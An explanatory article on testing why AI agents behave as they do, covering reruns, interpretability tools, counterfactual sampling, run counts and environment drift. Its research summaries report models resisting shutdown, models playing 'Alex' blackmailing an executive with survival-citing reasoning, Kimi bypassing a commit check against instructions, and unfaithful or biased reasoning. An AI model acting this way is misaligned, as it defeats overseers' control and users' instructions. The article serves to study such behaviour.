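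A participant in a one-week research project run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, repeated part of the test on o4-mini with Palisade's code. The model tampered with the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs under the original instructions and in none of 100 under the clarified ones. The participant notes that the test used one model, a small sample and Palisade's less strict criterion, and that resistance might return under more pressure.

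But besides setting the priority, the clarified instructions told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing. The DeepMind team's strict measure counted doing nothing as a failure to comply, so some of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent probably came from this second clarification. Palisade's attempts to clarify the instructions reduced the resistance without eliminating it, and the DeepMind researchers confirmed that those versions worked less well.

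Edits that add an explicit instruction are also hard to interpret, because the instruction can suppress a behaviour whatever its cause, as Lai's new rule for the telephone agent might have done. A control experiment gives better evidence. The researchers kept the original instructions but requested the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, which removed the conflict without telling the model what to do about it. All three models then complied every time. It is hard to see why a model with a strong drive to survive would accept a shutdown as soon as its sums were finished.

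The DeepMind researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance in this environment. They do not rule out a mild preference for survival, but say the environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to a push to complete the task, so the two groups disagree more about how much the results with clarified wording prove than about the cause.

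### What an account leaves out

Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations help an observer predict their answers, which is a reason to doubt that such explanations are poor guides to causes. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on the odd behaviours that CHIVE had found. They gave five predictor models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The predictors did no better when they also had the model's own explanation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Mayne and colleagues asked for judgements about tabular data, while CHIVE looks for mistakes and strange choices in open-ended work. If so, asking a model to explain itself is least useful for its most puzzling behaviour.

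One of CHIVE's examples resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study. Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning said the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from first to last on the list, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses. The drop shows that position mattered a great deal, but ruling out fame as a factor would take another edit, such as putting an obscure show first.

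A model's reasoning can also leave out what most influenced its response. A user asked the same model for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of those its reasoning contained nothing about how to portray him. With a fictional name in place of Wilson's, only 3 of 30 responses described a peacemaker, so the model's knowledge of the real man overrode the request. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) showed that such gaps also occur with ordinary prompts that contain no planted bias.

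A more serious objection is that the model reads its written reasoning before acting, so the reasoning is more than commentary. Macar and colleagues found that it is, but that it still isn't a complete account. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. On 40 questions, the hint raised the share of that wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied its opening sentences into a fresh prompt without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times.

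The more of the hinted reasoning Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, although the hint was gone. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, also appeared 30 per cent less often in hinted reasoning. They call this nudged reasoning. Each step is a real part of how the model reached its answer, but the hint influenced which steps it wrote.

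The same team found signs of this in job applications. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to decide whether to interview candidates for an IT position, varying the names on otherwise identical résumés to suggest different genders and ethnicities. Models almost never mention such influences in their reasoning. Yet on average about 77 per cent of the difference in interview decisions between applicants with names typical of Black women and those with names typical of White men was associated with which arguments appeared in the reasoning, such as the candidate being overqualified. That estimate comes from a statistical model, not reruns, and the pattern was significant for only five of the eight résumés. If the estimate is right, an auditor who checked each argument would find a genuine reason every time and miss the influence of the name.

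### Self-preservation in a blackmail decision

Macar and colleagues also tested a stated reason directly. In a scenario that Anthropic researchers devised, an AI model called Alex manages email for a fictional company. Alex reads that an executive will wipe Alex at five o'clock and that the executive is having an affair. Some models playing Alex threaten to reveal the affair, and their reasoning sometimes contains sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A reader could easily conclude that self-preservation was the motive.

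The researchers tested four reasoning models: two from the Qwen family, a Nemotron model based on Llama, and DeepSeek R1. For each model, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They sorted the sentences into six types, including assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan and self-preservation. They then removed each sentence and had the model continue 100 times from that point.

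One complication was that a model may write the same idea again a few lines later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and counted how many rounds this took. Self-preservation was the easiest type to remove in all four models, and took about one to four rounds. They measured the effect of sentence Sᵢ as

importance(Sᵢ) = D[ p(outcome | the idea in Sᵢ never appears) ‖ p(outcome | Sᵢ present) ],

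where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical. The outcomes ranged from explicit blackmail through veiled threats and professional appeals to acceptance.

The importance of self-preservation sentences, measured as a divergence, was only 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmailed half the time, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a change of roughly three percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email the executive about the affair, mattered considerably more. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements are more rationalisations than causes.

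They describe this as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part, since something inside the model could influence its choices without appearing in the text. Their evidence also comes from a single scenario. Removing the sentence about survival leaves in place the emails showing that someone is about to wipe the model, so the result concerns the stated reason and not the threat itself. To find out whether the threat matters, the researchers would have to edit the emails so that Alex was in no danger. The same distinction applies to the invoice agent. Removing "I should check for duplicates" from its reasoning could have no effect even if removing the ledger instruction from its prompt had a large one.

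### Investigating motives

*Model Incrimination* describes a general procedure for determining whether a model that does something alarming was misaligned (it knowingly went against what its developer or user wanted) or merely confused. The researchers built six environments in which models misbehave. They read the model's reasoning to collect possible motives, then changed the environment to test them. Because nobody knows the true motive, they accept an explanation only when independent experiments agree.

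In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type check to a software project and commit the change. The project already contained many type errors, which blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or, against its instructions, bypass the check, which it did in 13 per cent of runs. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work and claims that its approach was more proper than the user's.

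The model may have taken the shortcut to avoid effort or because it misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the rate fell smoothly. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes say that another agent should leave the errors alone. When asked, it never did. The researchers concluded that the model tended to choose the option that took less work.

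The researchers had less success in finding out whether the model knew the user would object to its cheating. If it did, it might try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose a narrower review after cheating. The researchers say their confidence in this result is limited because the model might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up. Although a successful prediction is good evidence for a motive, a failed one may only mean that the experiment was badly designed.

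A related investigation shows why reading alone cannot show which motives matter most. Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors for a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. The model added a warning to the email in 65 per cent of runs. When the investigators replaced the review with mundane content as a control, the warnings disappeared. They then removed the possible reasons one at a time. Removing the ethical content reduced the rate to 35 per cent, about three times the effect of any other single removal. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several reasons together.

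In its own justifications, the model had given many motives at once, and ethics wasn't the one it cited most often. The reruns also revealed an interaction that wasn't in any of the accounts. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but noticeably reduced the warnings once several other reasons for a warning had been removed. DeepSeek v3.2 never added a warning in the same situation, so even a well-tested explanation applied only to the model the investigators had tested.

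In all these studies, researchers formed hypotheses by reading the model's reasoning or asking it questions, then used reruns to choose between them. Gemini's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish its task, and removing the conflict between its orders confirmed this. Alex's reasoning suggested self-preservation, but resampling gave little support for this. Karvonen and colleagues think good hypotheses are now easy to find. They took four puzzling behaviours whose causes other researchers had found by studying models' internals, described them to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for five guesses at the cause of each. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. If a model can produce a plausible list of causes from a short description, the agent's own answer adds little unless it includes a cause that isn't on the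 list.

### Predicting reruns without running them

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Interpretability tools are meant to turn these into something people can read. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder writes descriptions of them, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features.

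They gave a predictor model the transcript of a behaviour and a claim that a specific edit would change how often it occurred. In half of the claims, the edit had really changed the rate, by at least 50 percentage points. In the other half it had changed it by at most 15. Some predictors could also use one of the tools up to five times. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

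| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder described one as causing the other for only 3 of the 479 effective edits the researchers checked.

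The top row shows that Claude Opus 4.8 was right about roughly 74 per cent of the claims from a careful reading of the transcript alone. That is far better than guessing, but about one prediction in four was wrong, and the investigator had thought all the ineffective edits promising enough to try.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the test is only a proxy for how researchers use these tools. Anyone who can run the model can run the edit, but the tools are most useful when nobody can design a clean edit, for example to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. The behaviours in CHIVE are also fairly simple, and the predictors could not use methods that alter the model's internals. In an accompanying article, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive evidence and verifying them by experiment where possible.

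CHIVE's results can also be used to train a model to predict its own reruns, which might make asking much more reliable. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each question showed the model its own transcript and asked whether an edit would change the behaviour. To save compute, they estimated how often each behaviour occurred from 10 responses instead of 30. After training, both models were about as accurate on new behaviours as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript.

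The researchers then tested the model on a kind of question it had not been trained on. They put a cue in the prompt, either the user's opinion about a moral dispute or a hint at the answer to an exam question, and asked the model whether removing the cue would change its answer.

| Model and cue | Said yes when the cue had mattered (before → after training) | Said yes when it had not (before → after training) |
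|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, the small model attributed its verdict to the cue nearly every time and the large one almost never did, so neither model's self-reports were very informative. Training improved both, but the large model still denied the influence of the user's opinion in 89 per cent of the cases where that opinion had changed its verdict. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker results. Those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the effects they described were stated confidently and often wrong.

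Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models have self-knowledge that an outsider would lack. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about one of the two, then on identical data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. An earlier study of the same pair found an advantage for self-prediction in the narrower setting of planted hints, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They also point out that training changes the model, so its explanations may describe the model as it was before training. In one experiment they added a penalty that kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, which solves that problem but did not improve the predictions. On this evidence, a trained model's answers about itself are about as informative as those of another model trained on the same data, which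 came from reruns.

### From odd behaviour to routine work

All these studies began with strange or alarming behaviour: blackmail, sabotage, a shortcut or a wrong answer. None tested why a model did an ordinary job properly. Karvonen and colleagues say their system could look for any kind of behaviour, but several of its rules would need to change for it to study routine success.

CHIVE's investigator chooses what to study by looking for the unexpected, so it would never pick out an invoice agent that holds back a duplicate bill. Someone would have to choose which successes to examine, and would have fewer clues to start from. Kimi's complaints about the work involved gave the investigators something to test, while an agent may handle a routine invoice with no more reasoning than "no earlier payment found".

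The system also selects for behaviour with one clear cause. Karvonen and colleagues discard claims whose mechanism is vague and edits that change several things together, which is reasonable for a fair test of predictors. They note that more capable models yield fewer behaviours with a concrete cause, and Qwen3.5-397B had the smallest set of usable claims. A competent agent's routine success is likely to be even harder to trace to one cause, because its instructions, tools and training may all contribute.

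The threshold for an effect would cause the most trouble, because CHIVE labels an edit as having no effect if the rate changes by 15 points or less. Deleting the invoice agent's ledger instruction lowers its success rate by only 5.5 points, so CHIVE would label that edit as having no effect, even though the company pays twelve times as many duplicates without the instruction.

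## Randomness in the model and how many reruns are needed

A loss of 5.5 points is hard to detect because an agent's behaviour varies between runs even when nothing has changed, which engineers call nondeterminism. The amount of variation determines how many reruns an engineer needs to tell a real difference between two versions from chance.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

Most of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 1 the sampler uses the model's probabilities as they are, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token.

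At temperature 0, the same request should produce the same text, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article, traces this to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The lab added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals.

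A model's output can vary with the number of requests in a batch. A server processes several customers' requests together, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on how many there are. This affects the rounding, which slightly shifts the probabilities. Where two tokens are nearly tied, the most likely one can change. Engineers often blame the graphics chips that run the models, whose many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab rejects this explanation. It ran the same matrix multiplication on a chip 1,000 times and got identical results.

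To measure the effect, the lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 texts said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The lab then rewrote the operations that add up numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

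LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the approach. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reduce the rounding errors themselves by storing the model in 16-bit numbers but calculating in 32-bit ones.

These remedies are for engineers who run the model on their own machines, since customers of a hosted service can't control how the provider batches their requests. Thinking Machines Lab described hosted services as nondeterministic in practice even at temperature 0, and a company that rents its model should assume this is still true unless the provider guarantees otherwise.

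Determinism is also of limited help. If an engineer reruns the invoice agent 30 times at temperature 0 on a deterministic server, all 30 results will be the same, so they are no more informative than one run. If the company's agent normally works at temperature 1, the engineer has also tested a different agent from the one the company uses.

### How much agents vary

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much tool-using agents vary from run to run. Six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. In one task, the agent had to find a colleague's address and email her about a meeting. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models.

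Yagubyan compared the runs of each task in pairs. To score the similarity of two tool sequences, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. The average similarity was 0.87. The arguments the agents passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, had an average overlap of 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5 per cent of the time. Depending on the model, ten runs of a task produced on average between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences.

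Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 comes from how Yagubyan measured it. If two runs call different tools at the same step, their arguments count as having no overlap, so a difference in tools lowers both scores. Yagubyan also reports that 60 per cent of the divergences began in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average, so runs had few later steps at which to diverge.

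Models failed more often on tasks where their choice of tools varied between runs. Where a model's tool sequences for a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, it completed the task correctly 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 61.2 per cent elsewhere. Variation in tool arguments had no significant relationship with success. The link between tool choice and success is partly a product of the scoring, which counted a run as wrong if it left out a required tool. Hard tasks may also cause both variation and failure. The link is therefore weak evidence for Yagubyan's advice to treat a run that departs from the usual tool sequence as likely to fail.

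Still, these results suggest that an engineer should count outcomes, such as how often the agent paid a bill twice, rather than compare texts, because two runs that do the same job will nearly always differ in wording.

### What would have happened in this run

Ordinary reruns without the ledger instruction show how often the invoice agent queries the ledger when the instruction is missing. They don't show what the agent would have done in one particular run, with the same random draws, if the instruction had been missing. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that researchers studying language models often confuse these questions. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which the first question is about an intervention and the second is about a counterfactual.

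Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps: working out from the observed case which chance events must have occurred (abduction), changing the one thing in question (intervention), and computing the result with the same chance events (prediction). The investigators of Flight 1549 did something similar when they programmed the simulators with the accident flight's winds.

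For a language model, the chance events are the sampler's random draws, and a technique called the Gumbel-max trick separates them from everything else. For each possible token, the sampler draws a random number, the noise, from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. It adds the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

token = argmax over v of [log p(v) + U(v)],

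where p(v) is the probability of token v and U(v) is its noise. Each token then comes up exactly as often as its probability says, but once the noise is fixed the choice is fully determined. An engineer can therefore keep the noise, change the prompt and see whether the choice changes.

For example, suppose the invoice agent must choose at one step between querying the ledger and paying at once. With the instruction, the probability that it queries the ledger is 95 per cent, and without the instruction it is 40 per cent.

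| | Noise for "query" | Noise for "pay" | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.2 | 1.0 | Query (0.15 against −2.00) | Pay (−0.72 against 0.49) |
| Run B | 1.5 | 0.3 | Query (1.45 against −2.70) | Query (0.58 against −0.21) |

The agent queried the ledger in both runs, and the logs look the same, but the instruction caused the query only in run A. Ordinary reruns could give only the average already calculated, about 58 per cent.

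To get the answer for a single run, the engineer needs that run's noise. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes far less memory than saving the noise for the whole vocabulary. When nobody saved the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise values that could have produced the text. In the invoice example, some of these values would be like those of run A and some like those of run B, and averaging over them gives 58 per cent again.

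The noise also has to come from the sampling method that the server actually used. Many samplers produce the same probabilities but respond differently to a change. For example, a sampler could draw one number between 0 and 1. With the instruction, it queries the ledger if the number is below 0.95. Without the instruction, it queries the ledger only if the number is 0.6 or higher. The probabilities are still 95 and 40 per cent, but the instruction now makes the difference in 63 per cent of the runs with a query. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that no number of ordinary reruns can tell two such samplers apart. If the company's own server uses the Gumbel method, the result for run A describes what that software would have done. For a hosted model, the result depends on an assumption about how the provider samples.

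Chatzi and colleagues chose the Gumbel method because it picks the original token again whenever a change doesn't make that token less likely relative to the others. They acknowledge criticism that this property suits only some applications.

### When the contexts diverge

Reusing the noise works well for one choice but less well for a long run. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about Captain Lyra's search for a magical island. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The new story matched the original for a few sentences, then diverged. Lyra's treasure faded away and left her in regret, while Maeve got her lost love back. The new name had slightly changed the probabilities, so one token came out differently, and every later token was generated from a different preceding text.

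Reusing the same random seed does not keep the noise aligned when an edit changes the length of the text. If the edited text is one token longer, every later token uses the noise that originally belonged to the token after it. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) solves much of this problem for agents that search for information by labelling the noise by the agent's turn, the line within the turn and the position within the line. If an edited turn is longer than the original, the next turn still starts with its own original noise.

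A deeper difficulty is that the same token can mean different things in different contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the altered game, it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. The noise that favoured "2" in the original game favours it again, so the method predicts that a cautious agent would turn reckless. The invoice agent would have the same problem if it chose from a numbered menu and an edit changed the order of the options.

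Pona and colleagues propose carrying over the meaning of the choice rather than the token. They assign each action to a category, such as cautious or courageous, and make actions of the observed category more likely in the new situation. The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works with hosted services. But the result depends on which categories someone chooses. If an invoice agent held a bill because the date looked old, its action could be categorised as "careful" or as "checks dates", and these categories would predict different behaviour on a bill with a new date.

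### What the conformal method guarantees

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, extend the same-noise method to an agent that acts on an outside system. An operator asks the agent in ordinary language to configure a mobile-phone base station, and the agent does so and reports the network's speed and delays. The method then estimates what the report would have been if the request had been different. It reuses the noise behind the agent's text and estimates the chance events in the network with a simulator.

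In 100 test cases, GPT-4 judged which report came closest to the true answer. It chose the same-noise report in 92 cases and a report from rerunning the system on the new request with fresh noise in the other eight. The researchers defined the true answer as a rerun with the same random seed, so a run with fresh noise, which estimates what usually happens, was bound to do worse on this test.

The researchers then add a statistical guarantee, using a technique known as conformal prediction. The method generates several possible reports and returns a set of them. It promises that

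P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R is the average share of cases in which the set contains no acceptable report. The user chooses ε and δ. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that calibration will yield a method whose sets miss no more than 10 per cent of the time. Calibration needs past cases with known true answers, of which the researchers used 150. If no setting of the method passes the test on those cases, the method returns nothing.

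The guarantee is an average over many cases like those in the calibration data. It does not give the chance that the set is right for one particular run, or identify which report in the set is right. A language model also labelled which reports were acceptable, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those labels. For routine work, an average can tell us very little. If deleting the ledger instruction changed the outcome for fewer than one bill in ten, a method that always predicted "no change" would satisfy ε = 0.1 without identifying any bill for which the instruction mattered.

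### How many reruns to make

An engineer who only wants to know the usual effect of a change can use ordinary reruns and ordinary statistics. If the agent succeeds in half of 30 runs, the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 points either way. For the difference between two such sets of 30 runs, the margin is about 25 points. Yagubyan's ten runs per task were too few by this standard. When Yagubyan split them in half, the consistency scores of the two halves correlated at only 0.66, and the paper recommends at least 30. Thirty runs are enough to find large effects like the one that changing the order of a list had on Qwen3's choice of television show, but not much smaller ones.

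When no rerun fails, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. An agent with a failure rate of 9.5 per cent still has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 30 times in a row, since 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. Thirty successes are therefore consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after n successes and no failures is 3/n. Showing that the agent fails less than 0.5 per cent of the time would take about 600 successes in a row.

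To compare two versions, the engineer needs enough runs to be likely to notice a real difference. A usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting it (the power) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none (the level). For success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

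| Comparison | Success rates | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger instruction deleted, payment tool's check on | 99.5% and 94% | about 160 |
| Ledger instruction deleted, payment tool's check off | 95% and 40% | about 8 |
| A change that doubles a very low failure rate | 99.5% and 99% | about 4,700 |
| A 10-point fall in a task that succeeds half the time | 50% and 40% | about 385 |

The formula is rough when there are few runs or few failures. With 160 runs of each version, the engineer would expect about one failure with the instruction and ten without it, so a few more runs would be wise. In the second row, a dozen runs would be safer than eight.

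The first two rows suggest a way to study routine success with few reruns. If the engineer switches off the payment tool's check in both versions, the effect of the ledger instruction is large enough to show up in a dozen runs. Those runs show what the instruction does when nothing else catches the duplicate. Measuring how much the company would lose by deleting the instruction today, with the check on, still takes 160 runs.

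Testing many edits takes more runs of each version. If the engineer tests each of 40 sentences in the prompt at the 5 per cent significance level and none of them matters, about two will appear to matter by chance. The simplest correction is to divide that level by 40, which raises the number of runs per version from 160 to about 340.

Runs on the same bill tend to turn out alike, so ten runs on each of 16 bills give less information about bills in general than one run on each of 160. If the correlation between runs of the same bill is 0.5, the standard correction makes the 160 runs on 16 bills equivalent to about 29 independent ones. Using the same bills for both versions recovers some of the lost precision, because the differences between bills then partly cancel out.

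Shared noise can also reduce the number of runs needed, because when the noise stays aligned, two runs differ mostly where the change matters. Surio and colleagues prove that the estimated average effect of a change remains unbiased even if the two runs soon diverge, because each run by itself is still an ordinary sample from the model. Poor alignment only makes the estimate less precise. Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of reruns needed with fresh noise, but only doubles it with well-aligned noise. In their experiments on question answering, the estimate of whether a decision had helped or hurt was wrong 21.7 per cent of the time with fresh noise and 6.9 per cent with shared noise.

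That saving would be much smaller for a reliable agent. Perfectly aligned noise would cut the number of runs needed by about 90 per cent for a fall of 5.5 points from a success rate of 50 per cent, but by only about 15 per cent for the fall from 99.5 to 94 per cent. The unedited agent almost never fails, so its results contain little chance variation for the shared noise to remove.

### Is the variation a defect?

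Variation caused by the server is a defect, because the handling of an invoice shouldn't depend on how many other customers are using the same machine. An engineer who controls the server can remove this variation, though the model will run somewhat slower. With sampling switched on, such small shifts in probability should hardly affect a success rate, so an evaluator can reasonably ignore them when counting outcomes. They matter more in a same-noise comparison, where a single changed token can change the rest of the run.

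Sampling variation is part of how the agent works. If the agent holds back a duplicate bill in 27 of 30 reruns, the three in which it pays the bill show a real risk to the company. A single rerun at temperature 0 would hide that risk, because at that setting the agent would either always hold the bill or always pay it.

A change can also affect how much an agent's runs vary without affecting its success rate. Yagubyan's agents were least consistent on vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. The overlap in their arguments was 0.52 on those tasks and 0.72 on the others. If the invoice agent worked in one way with the ledger instruction and in four different ways without it, the instruction was narrowing its choices, even if the agent still caught every duplicate in the test. An engineer should then try more unusual bills before deleting the instruction.

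Sampling makes it hard to answer questions about one particular run, for instance when a supplier disputes a payment. A company that runs its own model can prepare for such questions by storing the state of the random number generator with each log.

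## Changed surroundings and hidden state

Reusing a run's saved random draws doesn't correct for later changes to the ledger. An engineer usually investigates a payment weeks later, when more has changed than the edit being tested. Change in the agent's surroundings between the original run and the rerun is called environment drift. Hidden state is anything that affects a run but is missing from its log or from the snapshot, a saved copy of the environment at one moment. Either can alter a rerun's result, and the engineer may then attribute the difference to the edit.

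### How the world moves on

Suppose the invoice agent correctly paid a bill in March. If the engineer reruns the task on the live ledger in April, the agent finds the payment from its first run and holds the bill, even though the agent hasn't changed. Deleting the ledger entry would not restore the March conditions, because the money has left the account and the payment tool still has the invoice number on its list. Clerks have also posted other payments since then, the supplier may have new bank details, and the agent's login may have expired.

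Surroundings change more for agents that use the web. In *Grounded Scaling*, a position paper with no measurements of its own, Ding and Wang (2026) point out that websites deliberately vary their responses by testing different versions on different visitors, personalising results and blocking automated visitors. They calculate that a six-step task succeeds only 53 per cent of the time if each step works 90 per cent of the time. Likewise, if each of six tool results has a 90 per cent chance of being the same as before, only 53 per cent of reruns will receive identical results throughout. This assumes that the results change independently, which is doubtful because a single redesign can alter every page of a site.

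*SKILL.nb* (2026) tested real redesigns by moving 180 tasks on GitLab, a website for managing software projects, from version 15 to versions 16 and 18.9. The updates changed the page structure and the route through the pages, but the tasks stayed the same. Agents that started without stored notes did better on the newer versions. An engineer who ran the original prompt before such an upgrade and a shortened prompt after it might credit the shorter prompt for the improvement. By contrast, some agents that relied on notes from version 15 did worse after the move.

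The engineer can limit the effect of drift by alternating edited and unedited reruns on the same day, so that it affects both about equally. But the comparison then applies to current conditions, not those in which the original run succeeded. The reruns can also interfere with each other, since a payment made in one appears on the ledger in the next.

### When the model itself changes

The model itself can also change. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes software for recording agents' runs, notes that model weights, the numbers that training produces, can change without notice. A model's name may not reveal this. The records in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) include the model names "claude-sonnet-4-20250514", which contains a date, and "granite3.3_latest", which could refer to different weights next month. Some providers attach an identifier of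 the serving configuration to each response, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp received none when they tested one hosted model through an intermediary.

A silent update is most misleading when an engineer compares edited reruns from June with unedited reruns from March, because the update, the edit or both could have caused any difference in the results. Repeating the unedited reruns in June removes this problem and may also reveal the update, but only if the update is large.

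If the provider withdraws the model altogether, an engineer can still play back old runs exactly or re-execute their recorded actions in a restored environment, but can no longer do fresh or edited reruns. A company that runs an open model can keep the weights itself. If the model is hosted, the developer's preserved weights are little help to the company once the developer stops accepting requests to the model.

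The engineer could instead run both versions of the prompt on the replacement model. That would show whether the new model needs the ledger instruction, but not why the old model avoided paying twice in March. Anyone who may need to explain the old model's behavior should do the reruns while it is still in service.

### Live, frozen and stored environments

An engineer has three main choices of environment for a rerun, and Khatchadourian points out that engineers can use them to answer different questions. When the agent calls live tools again, the results reflect changes in the world as well as in the agent's behaviour.

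| Choice | What the agent acts on | If the edited agent asks something new | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live rerun | The real ledger as it is today | It gets today's answer | Drift, and real payments |
| Frozen copy | A saved ledger and a stand-in payment tool | It gets the original answer, if the copy is complete | Anything missing from the copy |
| Stored responses | Recorded results of the original tool calls | The log has no answer | Covers only what the original agent asked |

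A frozen copy is usually the best choice for an edited rerun, but someone has to build it, and it may be incomplete. *WebHarbor* (2026) builds working imitations of real websites that reset to a byte-identical state. An AI agent builds each copy by working through a list of tasks in a browser and adding whatever pages, records or forms are missing. The copy should therefore work well for those tasks, but an edited agent that takes an unusual route may reach a page that the copy lacks and fail for a reason that doesn't exist on the real site.

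Copies of whole websites also take up a lot of storage, especially in several versions. *TimeWarp* (2026) reduces the storage needed by letting an engineer swap out the part of the site that visitors see. The engineer can then change only the design and measure how much an agent's success depends on the old layout.

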